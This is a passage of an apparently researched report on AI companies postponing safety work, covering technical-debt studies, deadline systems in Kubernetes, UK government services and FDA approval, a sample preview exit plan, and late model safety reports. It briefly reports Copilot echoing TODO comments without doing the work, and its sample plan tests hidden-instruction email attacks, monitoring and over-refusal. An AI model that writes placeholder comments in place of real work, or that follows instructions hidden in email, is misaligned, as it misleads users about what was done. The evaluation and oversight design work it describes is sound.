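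Some technical debt is specific to AI. *PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) found 6,042 admitted debts in files that use commercial language models, and classified a sample of 998. The largest group specific to language models concerned prompts, with comments such as "TODO: refine the prompt template". A product's prompt often contains its safety instructions, so a comment like this can record a postponed safeguard. The paper did not count such cases separately.

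AI coding assistants can also copy TODO comments without doing the work they describe. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' writing, describes an experiment in which researchers gave Copilot 380 prompts based on TODO comments. Copilot often repeated the comment in its answer, for instance "TODO: check divide by zero", without adding the check. Anyone who treats TODO comments as a record of commitments therefore has to consider whether a person wrote them.

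In the largest study of AI-written code, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked at flaws that nobody had admitted. They scanned 302,600 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 projects and found 484,366 new flaws. Most only made the code harder to maintain, but 22,687 were possible security problems, and the assistants introduced about 1.5 times as many of these as they fixed. Of the flaws that could be tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version.

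About the same share of flaws remained whether they were less than three months old (21.3%) or more than nine months old (22.8%). If developers kept repairing flaws at a steady rate, far fewer of the older ones should have remained. The pattern suggests that developers fix a flaw soon or not at all, although the two groups come from different projects and different versions of the assistants.

In December 2024, the assistant Devin added a web request without a time limit, so the program could hang indefinitely if the other server failed to respond. The flaw was still there when Liu and colleagues checked the latest version. Another assistant's code in a Microsoft project might have let an attacker run commands in the project's database, and the maintainer removed it several weeks later.

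### What carries over to safety promises

In most of these studies, a large share of admitted work stayed undone for a year or more, which is good reason to distrust a promise backed only by a written admission. The studies also show that deleting an admission is poor evidence that the work was finished. If a company removes "coming soon" from a page about parental controls, readers should check that the controls exist.

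The percentages themselves do not apply to postponed safety work. Most TODO comments concern small matters such as untidy code or a missing feature, and customers and regulators do not read them. A promise to publish a system card is far more visible and sometimes backed by law, so developers should be more likely to keep safety promises than to resolve TODO comments.

Developers have a stronger selfish reason to repair technical debt than to add a missing safeguard. Technical debt slows down the team that owns the code, because its developers have to keep working around the flaw, whereas a missing safeguard mostly harms other people. When a chatbot lacks protection for minors, its engineers can work as fast as before, or faster, while teenagers and their parents suffer the harm. The company may be affected only later, through a lawsuit or bad press. If teams leave this much technical debt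 unrepaired even though it slows their own work, a company has little reason to expect that it will be better at finishing postponed safety work.

These studies do not show which of the two effects is stronger, so they do not justify a forecast such as "half of all postponed safety work will be done".

Making up postponed safety work also differs from repaying technical debt. A team that finally rewrites bad code ends the extra work it caused and has lost only time, but a company that finally adds a safeguard protects future users without helping those already harmed. Deleting a flawed component is often enough to settle technical debt, whereas withdrawing an unsafe product doesn't settle what the company owes the people who used it.

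Maldonado and colleagues point out that teams can reasonably leave some admitted technical debt in place, and Gerrit's sorting method is a fair example. Some postponed safety work also turns out to be unnecessary. But the Gerrit developers would have to use a bad sorting method themselves, while a company that decides a safeguard was never needed is judging a risk that falls mainly on others. The company should therefore record its reasons where someone else can challenge them.

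### A register of postponed safety work

A register is a list with one entry for each postponed obligation. A TODO comment usually contains only the first of the six fields an entry needs:

- **Obligation:** what the provider has to do, and which law, contract, policy or promise requires it.
- **Reason:** why the work can wait, stated so that someone can later check whether the reason still holds.
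- **Owner:** a named person with the authority and staff to finish the work.
- **Due date:** a date on the calendar, even if the work also depends on some event.
- **Interim protection:** what protects people until then.
- **Evidence of completion:** the test or document that will show the work is done, chosen in advance.

The code studies help explain several of these fields. Selvanayagam and colleagues quote one comment that reads "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3" (a tokenizer splits text into the units a model processes). Because the comment gives a reason, another developer can check whether an official tokenizer now exists. Many other comments were just the word "TODO", which gives a later reader nothing to check.

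The same study quotes "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", where accelerate is a software library that other people maintain. The work depends on an update that nobody may be watching for. Adding a date forces someone to check. The date is more effective if it triggers something automatically, as when beta software stops working on a set day.

The owner of postponed work need not be the person who took the shortcut. In *Does it matter who pays back Technical Debt?*, Tan, Feitosa and Avgeriou (2021) studied 36 open-source projects and found that the developers who introduced a flaw made about half of the repairs, and made them no sooner than other people did. A company can therefore choose an owner who has the authority and time to do the work, and should name a new one when that person leaves.

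The entry below is for an invented company that launches an office agent in beta on 11 January 2027. The agent reads and edits customers' files, but its actions do not yet appear in the customers' audit logs. Claude Cowork had much the same gap during its preview.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Record every action the agent takes on a customer's files in that customer's audit log. Our published security policy promises this for all products at general availability. |
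| Reason | The logging system cannot yet receive records from users' own computers. The engineering team expects to need ten weeks. |
| Owner | Maria Lind, head of platform engineering |
| Due date | 31 March 2027, or before the 501st user gets access, whichever comes first |
| Interim protection | The agent is off by default. No more than 500 people can use it, at companies that have accepted the gap in writing. It cannot open payroll, health or client folders, and it cannot delete files or send messages. The software keeps the earlier version of every file it edits. An engineer on duty can switch the agent off for everyone. |
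| Evidence of completion | The security team has the agent carry out 200 varied actions, including failed ones. A reviewer from outside the product team reconstructs all 200 from the audit log alone. |

The interim protection is the most important part of this entry because it limits exposure, keeps edits reversible and gives someone the power to stop the system. It is weakest on monitoring. Without a log, the company might not notice that the agent had read something it should not have, so the entry bars the agent from the most sensitive folders.

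If all 200 reconstructions succeed, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the log misses fewer than about 1.5% of similar actions. A company that needs stronger assurance can choose a larger number of reconstructions before the test, but should not lower it afterwards.

When the work ends, the owner should close the entry without deleting it, and record the date, the evidence and which of the six outcomes occurred. A later reader can then find in a few minutes the kind of information that Zampetti and colleagues had to search old commits for.

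After an accident, a register entry proves that the company knew a safeguard was missing, so a cautious lawyer may advise staff not to write one. But if staff follow that advice, the company will still have launched without the safeguard, and it will have no record of the interim protection that might show it acted responsibly. A register also contains only what people are willing to admit, which is a harder problem. None of these studies tested whether keeping a register gets safety work done sooner, and the second company's experience with its scanner suggests that a list alone will not.

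## Setting exit conditions and checking that postponed work was done

A register of postponed work can give every task a due date, but someone still has to enforce those dates. Outside AI, the software project Kubernetes, the British government and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have each tried to keep provisional status from lasting indefinitely. Their systems have all run long enough to show where they work and how people get around them.

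### Kubernetes: betas that expire

Kubernetes is open-source software that companies use to run applications across many machines. Its features go through alpha and beta stages before general availability. For years, the project switched on beta features by default to get feedback from real use. Kubernetes' *Moving Forward From Beta* (2020) describes how this gave vendors good reason to get a feature into beta, where every customer could use it, but much less reason to finish it.

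Kubernetes' *KEP-1635* (2019) proposed ending long betas. Ingress, an interface that directs outside traffic to applications, had been in beta since 2015, and PodSecurityPolicy, which restricts what applications can do on the machines that run them, since 2016. The proposal includes a complaint that a single actor was doing much of the work of moving stalled features forward.

The rule took effect in 2020 with version 1.19. Developers have three releases, or about nine months, to make a beta interface stable or publish a new beta version of it. The project then deprecates the old version, which warns users that it will be removed, and removes it about nine months later. If the developers do nothing, the project removes the old version on the same schedule without a replacement. The server software stops serving expired betas automatically, so nobody has to make an unpopular decision when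 the deadline arrives.

The proposal listed nine existing betas that had to meet the new deadline. Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* shows that eight of them, including Ingress, had become stable by version 1.21, one release before the deadline. The project removed the ninth, PodSecurityPolicy. This good record doesn't prove that the rule caused it. Four of the eight became stable in version 1.19 itself, so developers must have started that work before the rule took effect, though perhaps after they learned it was coming.

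PodSecurityPolicy is the most relevant of the nine because it was itself a safeguard. Companies relied on it in production, but its maintainers thought its design was too flawed to finish. TechTarget's *Kubernetes security project faces reckoning over beta status* reports that they had to decide its future in late 2020, because under the rule it would otherwise disappear in version 1.25. They agreed to retire it and build a replacement. Tabitha Sable, who was drafting the plan, wanted to avoid a "dead zone" in which the old control was gone and users had no good alternative. According to Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy* (2022), the replacement became stable in version 1.25, the same release that removed the original. An AI company that copies this rule should make access to the preview expire and keep the safeguards running until access has ended.

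Developers can also restart the time limit by publishing another beta. The interfaces for flow control, which manages requests to the server, went through three beta versions before becoming stable in Kubernetes 1.29. Renewal takes work, but users do much of it because they have to update their configurations for each new version. Kubernetes also allows exceptions to its policy and promises to announce them in its release notes.

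Kubernetes later decided that expiry deadlines for beta features were not enough. Its *KEP-3136* cites a survey in which over 90% of administrators had left beta interfaces switched on in production, although the documentation recommended against using them there. Kubernetes stopped switching on new beta interfaces by default. In 2025, after five years of enforcing deadlines for postponed work, Kubernetes began requiring developers, in *KEP-5241*, to finish all security, monitoring and testing work on a feature before turning it on by default. The only work they may postpone to the beta period is fixing problems found during it.

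### British government services: a judge but no deadline

In the UK, a team building a digital service must pass assessments at the end of alpha, before opening a beta to the public, and before going "live". The Government Digital Service (GDS) leads these assessments, and Civil Service World's *GDS to reinvent Service Standard* (2026) reports that they have been mandatory for 12 years. Assessors check 14 points, including security, privacy and accessibility.

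A red rating means the team must stop and go through another assessment. With an amber rating, the team can continue but should fix the problems within three months. According to the Department for Education's *Get an assessment report*, the Cabinet Office will not approve spending on a service that has not been assessed.

Government Digital Service's *What we've learned from almost 100 assessments* (2015) put the pass rate at about 70%. That figure is more than ten years old, so today's rate may be quite different. An online inheritance tax service failed because assessors thought it followed the old paper form too closely. The team simplified it and passed the second time.

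*How the live phase works* sets out what a team must show before its service can leave beta and go live, but sets no deadline for doing so. *Digital transformation exemplar services* counted 15 live services, nine in beta and one in alpha among the 25 that the government chose as models for its digital programme. There is no official count for all services. Volunteers maintain a list of over 400, described in X-GOVUK's *Maintaining a list of GOV.UK services*. The list has several times as many services in beta as live. Some entries may be out of date, but the services it lists as in beta include major ones such as Universal Credit and passport applications.

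A service in public beta has already passed two assessments, so a long beta is not necessarily unsafe. But its team may never face the third, the live assessment. Of 50 reports in the government's public archive, *Service Standard reports*, only two have titles that identify them as live assessments.

The assessment system makes staying in beta somewhat inconvenient. The energy regulator Ofgem runs a service through which energy companies report home insulation work. The *Great British Insulation Scheme suppliers reporting service Beta reassessment* (2024) gave the service an amber rating and let it open to the public. Until the service passes a live assessment, Ofgem cannot turn off the older service it replaces, cut the team to a maintenance level or remove the beta banner. The first two restrictions cost money every month, which gives managers a reason to finish, but they would have little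 effect on a service that replaces nothing and has a small team.

In *Evolving the Service Standard for the future of public services* (2026), the Government Digital Service (GDS) proposes moving from a "static, assessment-led model" to continuous improvement. GDS acknowledged in *Service assessments improvements* (2020) that it had no planned formal contact with teams between the live assessment and their next request for money, a weakness that continuous checking could address. GDS has not said that it will abolish the assessments, but doing so would remove the British system's best feature, which is that someone outside the team can refuse permission to continue.

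### Accelerated approval: selling drugs before the final trial

The FDA has let companies sell some drugs for serious conditions on preliminary evidence since 1992. Under accelerated approval, a company shows that its drug improves a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that probably predicts a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients actually benefit (ICER, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, 2026). The trial is a postponed obligation, because patients take the drug before the company has shown that it works.

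IntuitionLabs (2026) compiled published studies and found that 50% to 64% of accelerated approvals had become full approvals and 5% to 23% had ended in withdrawal, with the rest still pending. The ranges are wide partly because the studies cover different years. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026), which covers 1992 to 2025, reports that the FDA withdrew 8% of all accelerated approvals because the drug lacked a clinical benefit, 3% because nobody had run the confirmatory trial, and 2% for safety reasons. Manufacturers requested 92% of the withdrawals.

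The US health department's inspector general found in September 2022 that more than a third of drugs with accelerated approval had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that 34% of those trials were past their original completion dates, according to Premier Research's *Accelerated Approval and Confirmatory Trials*. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval* reports that 104 drugs had incomplete trials in late 2022, with an average delay of 20 months. Its wording implies that all 104 were late, which conflicts with the 34% figure. The lower figure is more plausible, since some of the drugs would have been too new for their trials to be due.

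A company can earn a great deal from a drug whose trial is overdue. BioWorld reported that two public insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, had spent more than $18 billion over a few years on 18 such drugs. A company wants to finish the trial and get full approval if it expects good results, but it makes more money by going slowly if it expects bad ones.

Approval also makes the trial harder to run. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. AI companies can run into the same problem. A company can test whether a new safeguard reduces harm by comparing users with and without it during a limited preview, but it loses that comparison if it gives everyone the same version on the first day.

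In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* reports that of 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023, only a vaccine for a tropical disease had no confirmatory trial under way or completed. The FDA has also begun refusing drugs whose confirmatory trials are not far enough along. One year of approvals is not enough to tell whether trials now finish sooner, but the reform lets the FDA put pressure on companies before sales begin, when it has the most power over them.

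### What each system is missing

| | Kubernetes betas | UK digital services | US accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The beta stops working after about 18 months | The service stays in beta | The drug stays on sale |
| Who judges the work | The project's own contributors | Assessors from outside the team | The FDA |
| What delay costs | Developers must publish a new version or lose the interface, and users must adapt | The team keeps its full staff and any older service, and may lose funding | Little once sales begin, but since 2022 a late start can block approval |

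The expiry date is probably the most useful of these features, because it works even when everyone has forgotten the unfinished task. But without an outside judge, a provider can renew a preview indefinitely or declare the product finished the day before the deadline. Delay also has to have consequences for the provider, because if only users suffer when a preview ends, they will pressure the provider to extend it.

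A fixed end date can encourage a team to rush. According to an early message about the proposal, *Require features to transition out of beta*, Kubernetes allows a new beta version partly for this reason. A good plan should therefore permit an extension but make it unattractive.

### A sample exit plan for an AI assistant

Suppose that an invented company offers a paid preview of an assistant that reads users' email, drafts replies and changes calendar entries. Users must approve each email before the assistant sends it. The company publishes these terms on launch day:

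| Term | Plan |
|---|---|
| Dates | 1 March to 31 August 2027. Access ends automatically on 31 August unless the decision-maker has signed the release. |
| User cap | 500 adults until 15 April, then 5,000 if nothing has triggered an emergency stop. The sign-up system enforces both limits. |
| Decision-maker | Ines Falk, head of security. She reports to the board, and her bonus does not depend on the launch. |
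| Outside judge | A testing firm chooses the samples, grades the results and publishes a summary, whatever Falk decides. |
| Extension | One, for 60 days. The company admits no new users, stops charging existing ones and announces which test the assistant failed. |
| Emergency stop | An engineer switches the assistant off if it sends an email without approval or if an attacker uses it to take data from a real account. |

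To leave preview, the assistant has to pass all six tests:

| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts addressed to the wrong person or containing someone else's private information | 6,000 random drafts, from users who agreed to the review | None |
| Attacks through instructions hidden in incoming email | 1,000 attempts that the developers have not seen | No more than 5 succeed |
| Monitoring | 200 staged failures mixed with normal use | The monitor catches at least 180 |
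| Undoing calendar changes | 300 changes | The software restores all 300 |
| Emergency switch-off | 3 unannounced drills, one of them at night | Under 15 minutes each time |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2,000 random requests | No more than 60 |

The sample sizes determine how much a pass shows. By the rule of three, no failures in 6,000 drafts gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. Five successful attacks in 1,000 would give the same confidence that the success rate is below about 1.1%, but only for attacks like the ones in the test.

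Repeating a test until the assistant passes would defeat its purpose. If the true rate of bad drafts were exactly 1 in 2,000, the assistant would have about a 5% chance of passing a single attempt by luck, and about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. The company should therefore allow itself only two attempts, and before the second it should fix the cause of the failure and draw a new sample.

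The pass marks also depend on how people will use the product. If 200,000 users each request ten drafts a day, a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would produce 1,000 bad drafts daily. That may be tolerable while users read every email before it goes out. If the company later lets the assistant send email on its own, it needs a new plan with a much stricter limit.

A company can't sensibly choose some thresholds, such as the acceptable rate of mistaken refusals, before seeing how people use the product. It can set those after the first 500 users, as long as it publishes them before it collects the results that will decide the release. Changing a threshold after seeing those results should count as failing the test.

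### How an outsider can check a release

Few providers publish a plan this specific, so a journalist, customer or researcher who wants to check a release usually has to piece together what the provider promised. They can do it in four steps.

1. **List the promises made at launch.** Save the announcement, help pages, terms, safety policy and system card, and give each promise its own row with the exact wording and any deadline. Add duties that come from law. Keep "we will" separate from "we hope to", since only the first is a commitment.
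2. **Date each promise and each change.** Release notes often give the day on which a feature arrived. For pages that the provider has edited, use dated copies from a web archive. If a copy from 3 May says "coming soon" and the next, from 20 June, does not, the change happened between those dates, and the record should give the whole range.
3. **Look for proof that the provider did the work.** A missing "coming soon" is not proof. Try the control, read the test report or find a customer who uses the feature. Then ask the provider, and record the question and the answer, or the lack of one.
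4. **Assign one of the six outcomes, with the date of the check.** Compare the finished work with the original promise, not with a later and weaker version of it. A second person should classify the same evidence independently, since some cases are borderline.

Ofgem's insulation service shows that even when a government publishes its assessments, it can be hard to tell when postponed work was due and whether it was done. The assessors met on 27 June 2024 and gave the team three months to fix problems in the help it offers people who struggle to use the service online. The work was due in late September, but the public could not read about the deadline until the government published the report on 14 October.

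An outsider checking Ofgem's work would search the public archive for a follow-up, since the archive includes reviews of amber ratings as well as full assessments. If there is none, the right entry is "still open", with a note that the outsider found no public evidence that the work was done. The team may well have finished it and recorded that elsewhere. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Preparing for an assessment*, for example, says that teams record their progress on amber points in a document that the assessors can see.

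### Why unfinished cases belong in the count

Anyone who checks many releases and averages only the cases in which the provider finished the postponed work will underestimate how long such work usually takes, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished on the day of the count.

Suppose ten companies launched previews at different times and each promised a safety report. By 31 December, five had published their reports, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 months after launch. The other five had still not published theirs after 2, 5, 9, 12 and 12 months. A company could truthfully say that the median delay among published reports was three months, even though two of the ten reports were still missing a year after launch.

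Counting the open cases as if they had finished on 31 December would also be wrong, because the real delays will be longer. Statisticians use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each case for as long as it has been observed. For each month in which a report appeared, it calculates what share of the reports still missing and under observation just before then remained missing afterwards. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated chance that a report is still missing.

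| Months after launch | Reports still missing and under observation | Published at that point | Estimated share still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 69% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 57% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 43% |

At two months, for example, eight of the nine remaining reports were still missing, so the estimated share still missing is 90% × 8/9 = 80%. The number under observation then falls to seven, because one report appeared and another company had launched only two months before the count. The estimated share still missing first drops below half at six months, so the estimated median delay is six months, twice the figure from the finished cases alone. The estimate is rough because it uses only ten reports. It also assumes that reports for recent launches will take as long as those for older ones, which may be false if companies have become slower.

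Research on accelerated approval faces the same problem. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* concludes that drugs can generally expect full approval within about four years. For drugs approved between 2021 and 2025, however, the study relies on companies' current estimates of when their trials will finish, and those dates can slip. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano estimate how many patients are affected by delays. They searched the FDA's database for trials whose reports were originally due before the end of 2025 but which the FDA still listed as "ongoing" or "delayed". Using the original due date matters because a company could otherwise make a late trial look punctual by getting a new deadline.

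Promises that will never produce a report should be counted separately. If a company withdraws its product or drops the promise, calling the case "still open" implies that the report may yet arrive, and leaving it out hides a failure. When Biogen gave up its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2024, it also stopped a confirmatory trial that had enrolled about 1,000 patients. Aduhelm would be missing from a count of finished trials, and eventually from a count of overdue ones. The checker should therefore publish how many cases had each of the six outcomes alongside any figure for the typical delay.

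## How late safety reports have come for models released as previews

A missing system card is the easiest kind of postponed safety work to follow up, because cards are public and dated, so anyone can compare a card's date with the launch date. Most leading developers have also promised governments, in three sets of voluntary commitments, to publish such reports.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

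The first promises to publish safety reports came in July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, agreed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety tests, the model's main limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing.

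Under the White House wording, a preview open to anyone is plainly a public release, with no exception for unfinished models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave "trusted partners" a preview of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request before launching it to the public on 9 July 2026. Because that preview was limited to chosen partners, OpenAI owed no report until July.

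The words "within scope" also limit which models need a report. The July text covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company can release its best model without a report if a rival's model is stronger. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Even under that version, a company doesn't have to report on a model weaker than its most advanced one, however many people use it.

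In October 2023 the G7 governments published a voluntary code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases" without specifying that they be public, so a restricted preview could count. But it also describes red-teaming as a test of a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". A company might argue that its experimental model is still in development and no report is due yet, though that argument would be weak if the model had millions of users.

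Sixteen companies made the third set of promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess a model's risks before "deploying" it, to be open about how they did so, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played. They may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The text does not define deployment, so a company can claim that an experimental release does not count.

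None of the three commitments sets a deadline for the report. The White House text states that the report's purpose is for people to understand the known capabilities and limits of the systems they use. A report published three weeks after launch does not serve that purpose for the first three weeks, but the company can still say it met its commitment.

The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so nobody had the job of deciding such disputes. Wang and colleagues did some of that monitoring by scoring what 16 signatories had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Their seven criteria for public reporting cover what a company has published, such as safety tests and limitations, but not when, so a company could get full marks even if all its reports were late.

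### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. The company advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which makes it hard to argue that the model was outside the White House scope. Within days, Google opened it to all of Gemini's hundreds of millions of free users. According to TIME, the company wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

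On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, noted that the report still had not appeared. The spokesperson also had not answered a question about whether British or American government testers had seen the model.

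On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because Google released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback. Doshi said Google had already tested the model and would publish a card describing those tests when it launched the production version. This is an unusually clear statement that a preview label postponed a safety obligation. However, Google had released the model to every free user, which is hard to reconcile with the description "limited".

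Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight. The card gives the model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, most of them next to rivals' scores, but only five automated safety and tone results, each expressed as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's content policies in text fell by 3.6 percentage points. The card doesn't give the rate for either model, so the fall could have been from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%.

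Google said it had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but left out the results. It promised a separate report on them "soon", and a detailed technical report after the whole Gemini 2.5 series became generally available.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he considered two explanations: Google might not have finished testing before the release, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

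Doshi's statement fits the second explanation better. If Google had finished its tests, users had the protection of testing but lacked information about the model's safety. That is a smaller failure than skipping the tests, but nobody outside the company could tell which had happened. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* explained that this mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Google was claiming to have a better model.

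On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google expanded the card to 17 pages and added the results on dangerous capabilities. It had found "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, but none that it judged dangerous yet. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute counted eight pages on the most serious risks in the new card and rated the material on cyberattacks as highly detailed. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini had 16 pages on such risks, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 had 36.

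*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) dates the longer technical report to late June, about three months after the first release. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers four models, two of them from the earlier 2.0 generation, and when a company writes one report for a whole family, the delay is longest for the models it released first.

Google took even longer to identify its outside testers. The April update mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google then told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after the release, so the pre-release testing Google had claimed did not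 include any by the British government.

Of the six outcomes, "met late" best describes the dangerous-capability results. The promise to explain the role of outsiders fits "met in weaker form", because Google explained their role five months late and in reply to a journalist.

### Fifteen releases from 2024 to 2026

The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with 14 other releases. "None" in the second column means the developer launched the model or tool as an ordinary product.

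| Release | Label | Released | First report | Delay | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | Preview | 12 September 2024 | Same day | None | None noted |
| OpenAI o1 | None | 5 December 2024 | Same day | None | Many results came from an earlier version |
| OpenAI Deep Research | None | February 2025 | February 2025 | 22 days | No report at launch |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Pro | Experimental | February 2025 | No card listed | Never published, as far as Google's list shows | Everything |
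| xAI Grok 3 | Beta | February 2025 | None found by July 2025 | At least four months | Everything |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | Research preview | 27 February 2025 | Same day | None | None noted |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental, then preview | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Dangerous-capability results took 34 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | None | April 2025 | None planned | No report | Everything |
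| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | None | 16 April 2025 | At launch | None | None noted |
| xAI Grok 4 | None | July 2025 | None by 29 August 2025, according to TIME | Open at that date | Everything, at that date |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | Preview | 18 November 2025 | Same day | None | None noted |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro | None | 11 December 2025 | None of its own | No separate report | Tests of the Pro version |
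| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | Preview | 19 February 2026 | Same day | None | None noted |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | None | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | No separate report | Tests of the Pro version |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted release | About two weeks before 13 October 2026 | By 13 October 2026 | Two weeks at most | None noted |

The dates of Google's later cards come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which gives only the day the company published or last updated each one. The Gemini 3 Pro card is dated the day the model launched, so it cannot have been late. The Argon card is dated the day Google presented its safety work, but an earlier version may have existed.

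The safety reports for Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro both came 22 days late. They are the only late reports whose delays are known, and the figure excludes reports that never appeared.

Some reports are missing because the company decided the model didn't need one. OpenAI declined to write one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and some of the company's other models beat it on many benchmarks. This fits the White House wording, which covers only models beyond the frontier. But Kahn and Nolan note that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose system card had identified some risks below the company's danger threshold. Without new tests, readers could not know whether GPT-4.1's risks were also below that threshold.

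Google DeepMind's only comment on Gemini 2.0 Pro is that it released the model "as an experimental model only". The company seems to think that label is reason enough not to have a model card.

A report published on time can also contain very little. Meta had published a model card for Llama 4 by 9 April 2025, within days of releasing the model without a preview label. The Future of Life Institute found that the card had one page on the most serious risks and no numerical results for them. Google's expanded card was a month late but included more information about dangerous capabilities than Meta's.

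### When the report describes a different version

OpenAI released the finished version of its reasoning model o1 in December 2024 with a system card in which some results made the model look worse than the preview. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said the company had run its catastrophic-risk tests on an earlier checkpoint (a version saved during training) that was worse at following instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later.

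A model that follows instructions badly will fail at tasks a better version can do, so the card probably understated what o1 could help someone do. OpenAI had rated it a medium risk for help with weapons of mass destruction and a low risk for cyberattacks. Those ratings may have been right for the finished model, but tests of a weaker version could not establish that. According to thezvi, Roon blamed the pace of progress, which forced the company to write cards more often.

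The card for o1 was on time, since it came out with the product, but part of the safety work was still missing on launch day. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro has a milder version of this problem. Its title refers to the preview, but its capability scores come from the experimental version of 25 March, and Google did not say in the card whether the two versions were identical.

OpenAI's Pro models are harder to judge because the company released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking together on 5 March 2026 but published a system card only for Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author criticised this in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. They had noticed an earlier case after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper model they had meant to test. GPT-5.2 Pro scored much better than they expected, and they could find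 no published safety results to compare with theirs.

After readers objected, Mahajan and the co-author wrote in a correction that a Pro model is probably the ordinary model with extra software that runs several attempts and selects the best answer. OpenAI has used this arrangement since at least o3-pro, and appears to hold that if the underlying model is safe, any system that runs it several times is also safe.

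That reasoning holds only when the underlying model is well below a danger threshold. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. If the software makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a success, the combined system succeeds about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Real attempts are not independent and real software picks wrong answers, so the gain would be smaller, but the system could still cross a threshold that the model alone does not reach.

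OpenAI has accepted this point in at least one case, testing the biological capabilities of GPT-5 Pro separately because the ordinary model was already near the threshold. A company that relies on one card for two products should say how far below the threshold the tested one was. Mahajan and a co-author also propose that a team of one to three people outside the laboratories run a standard set of safety tests whenever a major model is released without a substantial card. The team could produce results within days, but only after the public has access to the model.

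### Does the preview label cause the delay?

The 15 releases do not show that preview labels made safety reports later. Seven had a public preview, experimental or beta label, and four of those had a report on launch day. Another seven had no label, and only two of those, o1 and the o3 and o4-mini pair, had a report on launch day. Leaving out the two Pro models, on the view that they needed no card of their own, changes the unlabelled count to two of five.

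This sample is too small and selective to show that labels help. Journalists and bloggers write about missing reports and seldom about punctual ones, so failures are overrepresented in the unlabelled group. Adding more routine launches like GPT-5, which had no preview label and came with a same-day safety report, would improve that group's record.

Comparing releases by the same company gives somewhat better evidence, because it removes differences in the companies' general habits:

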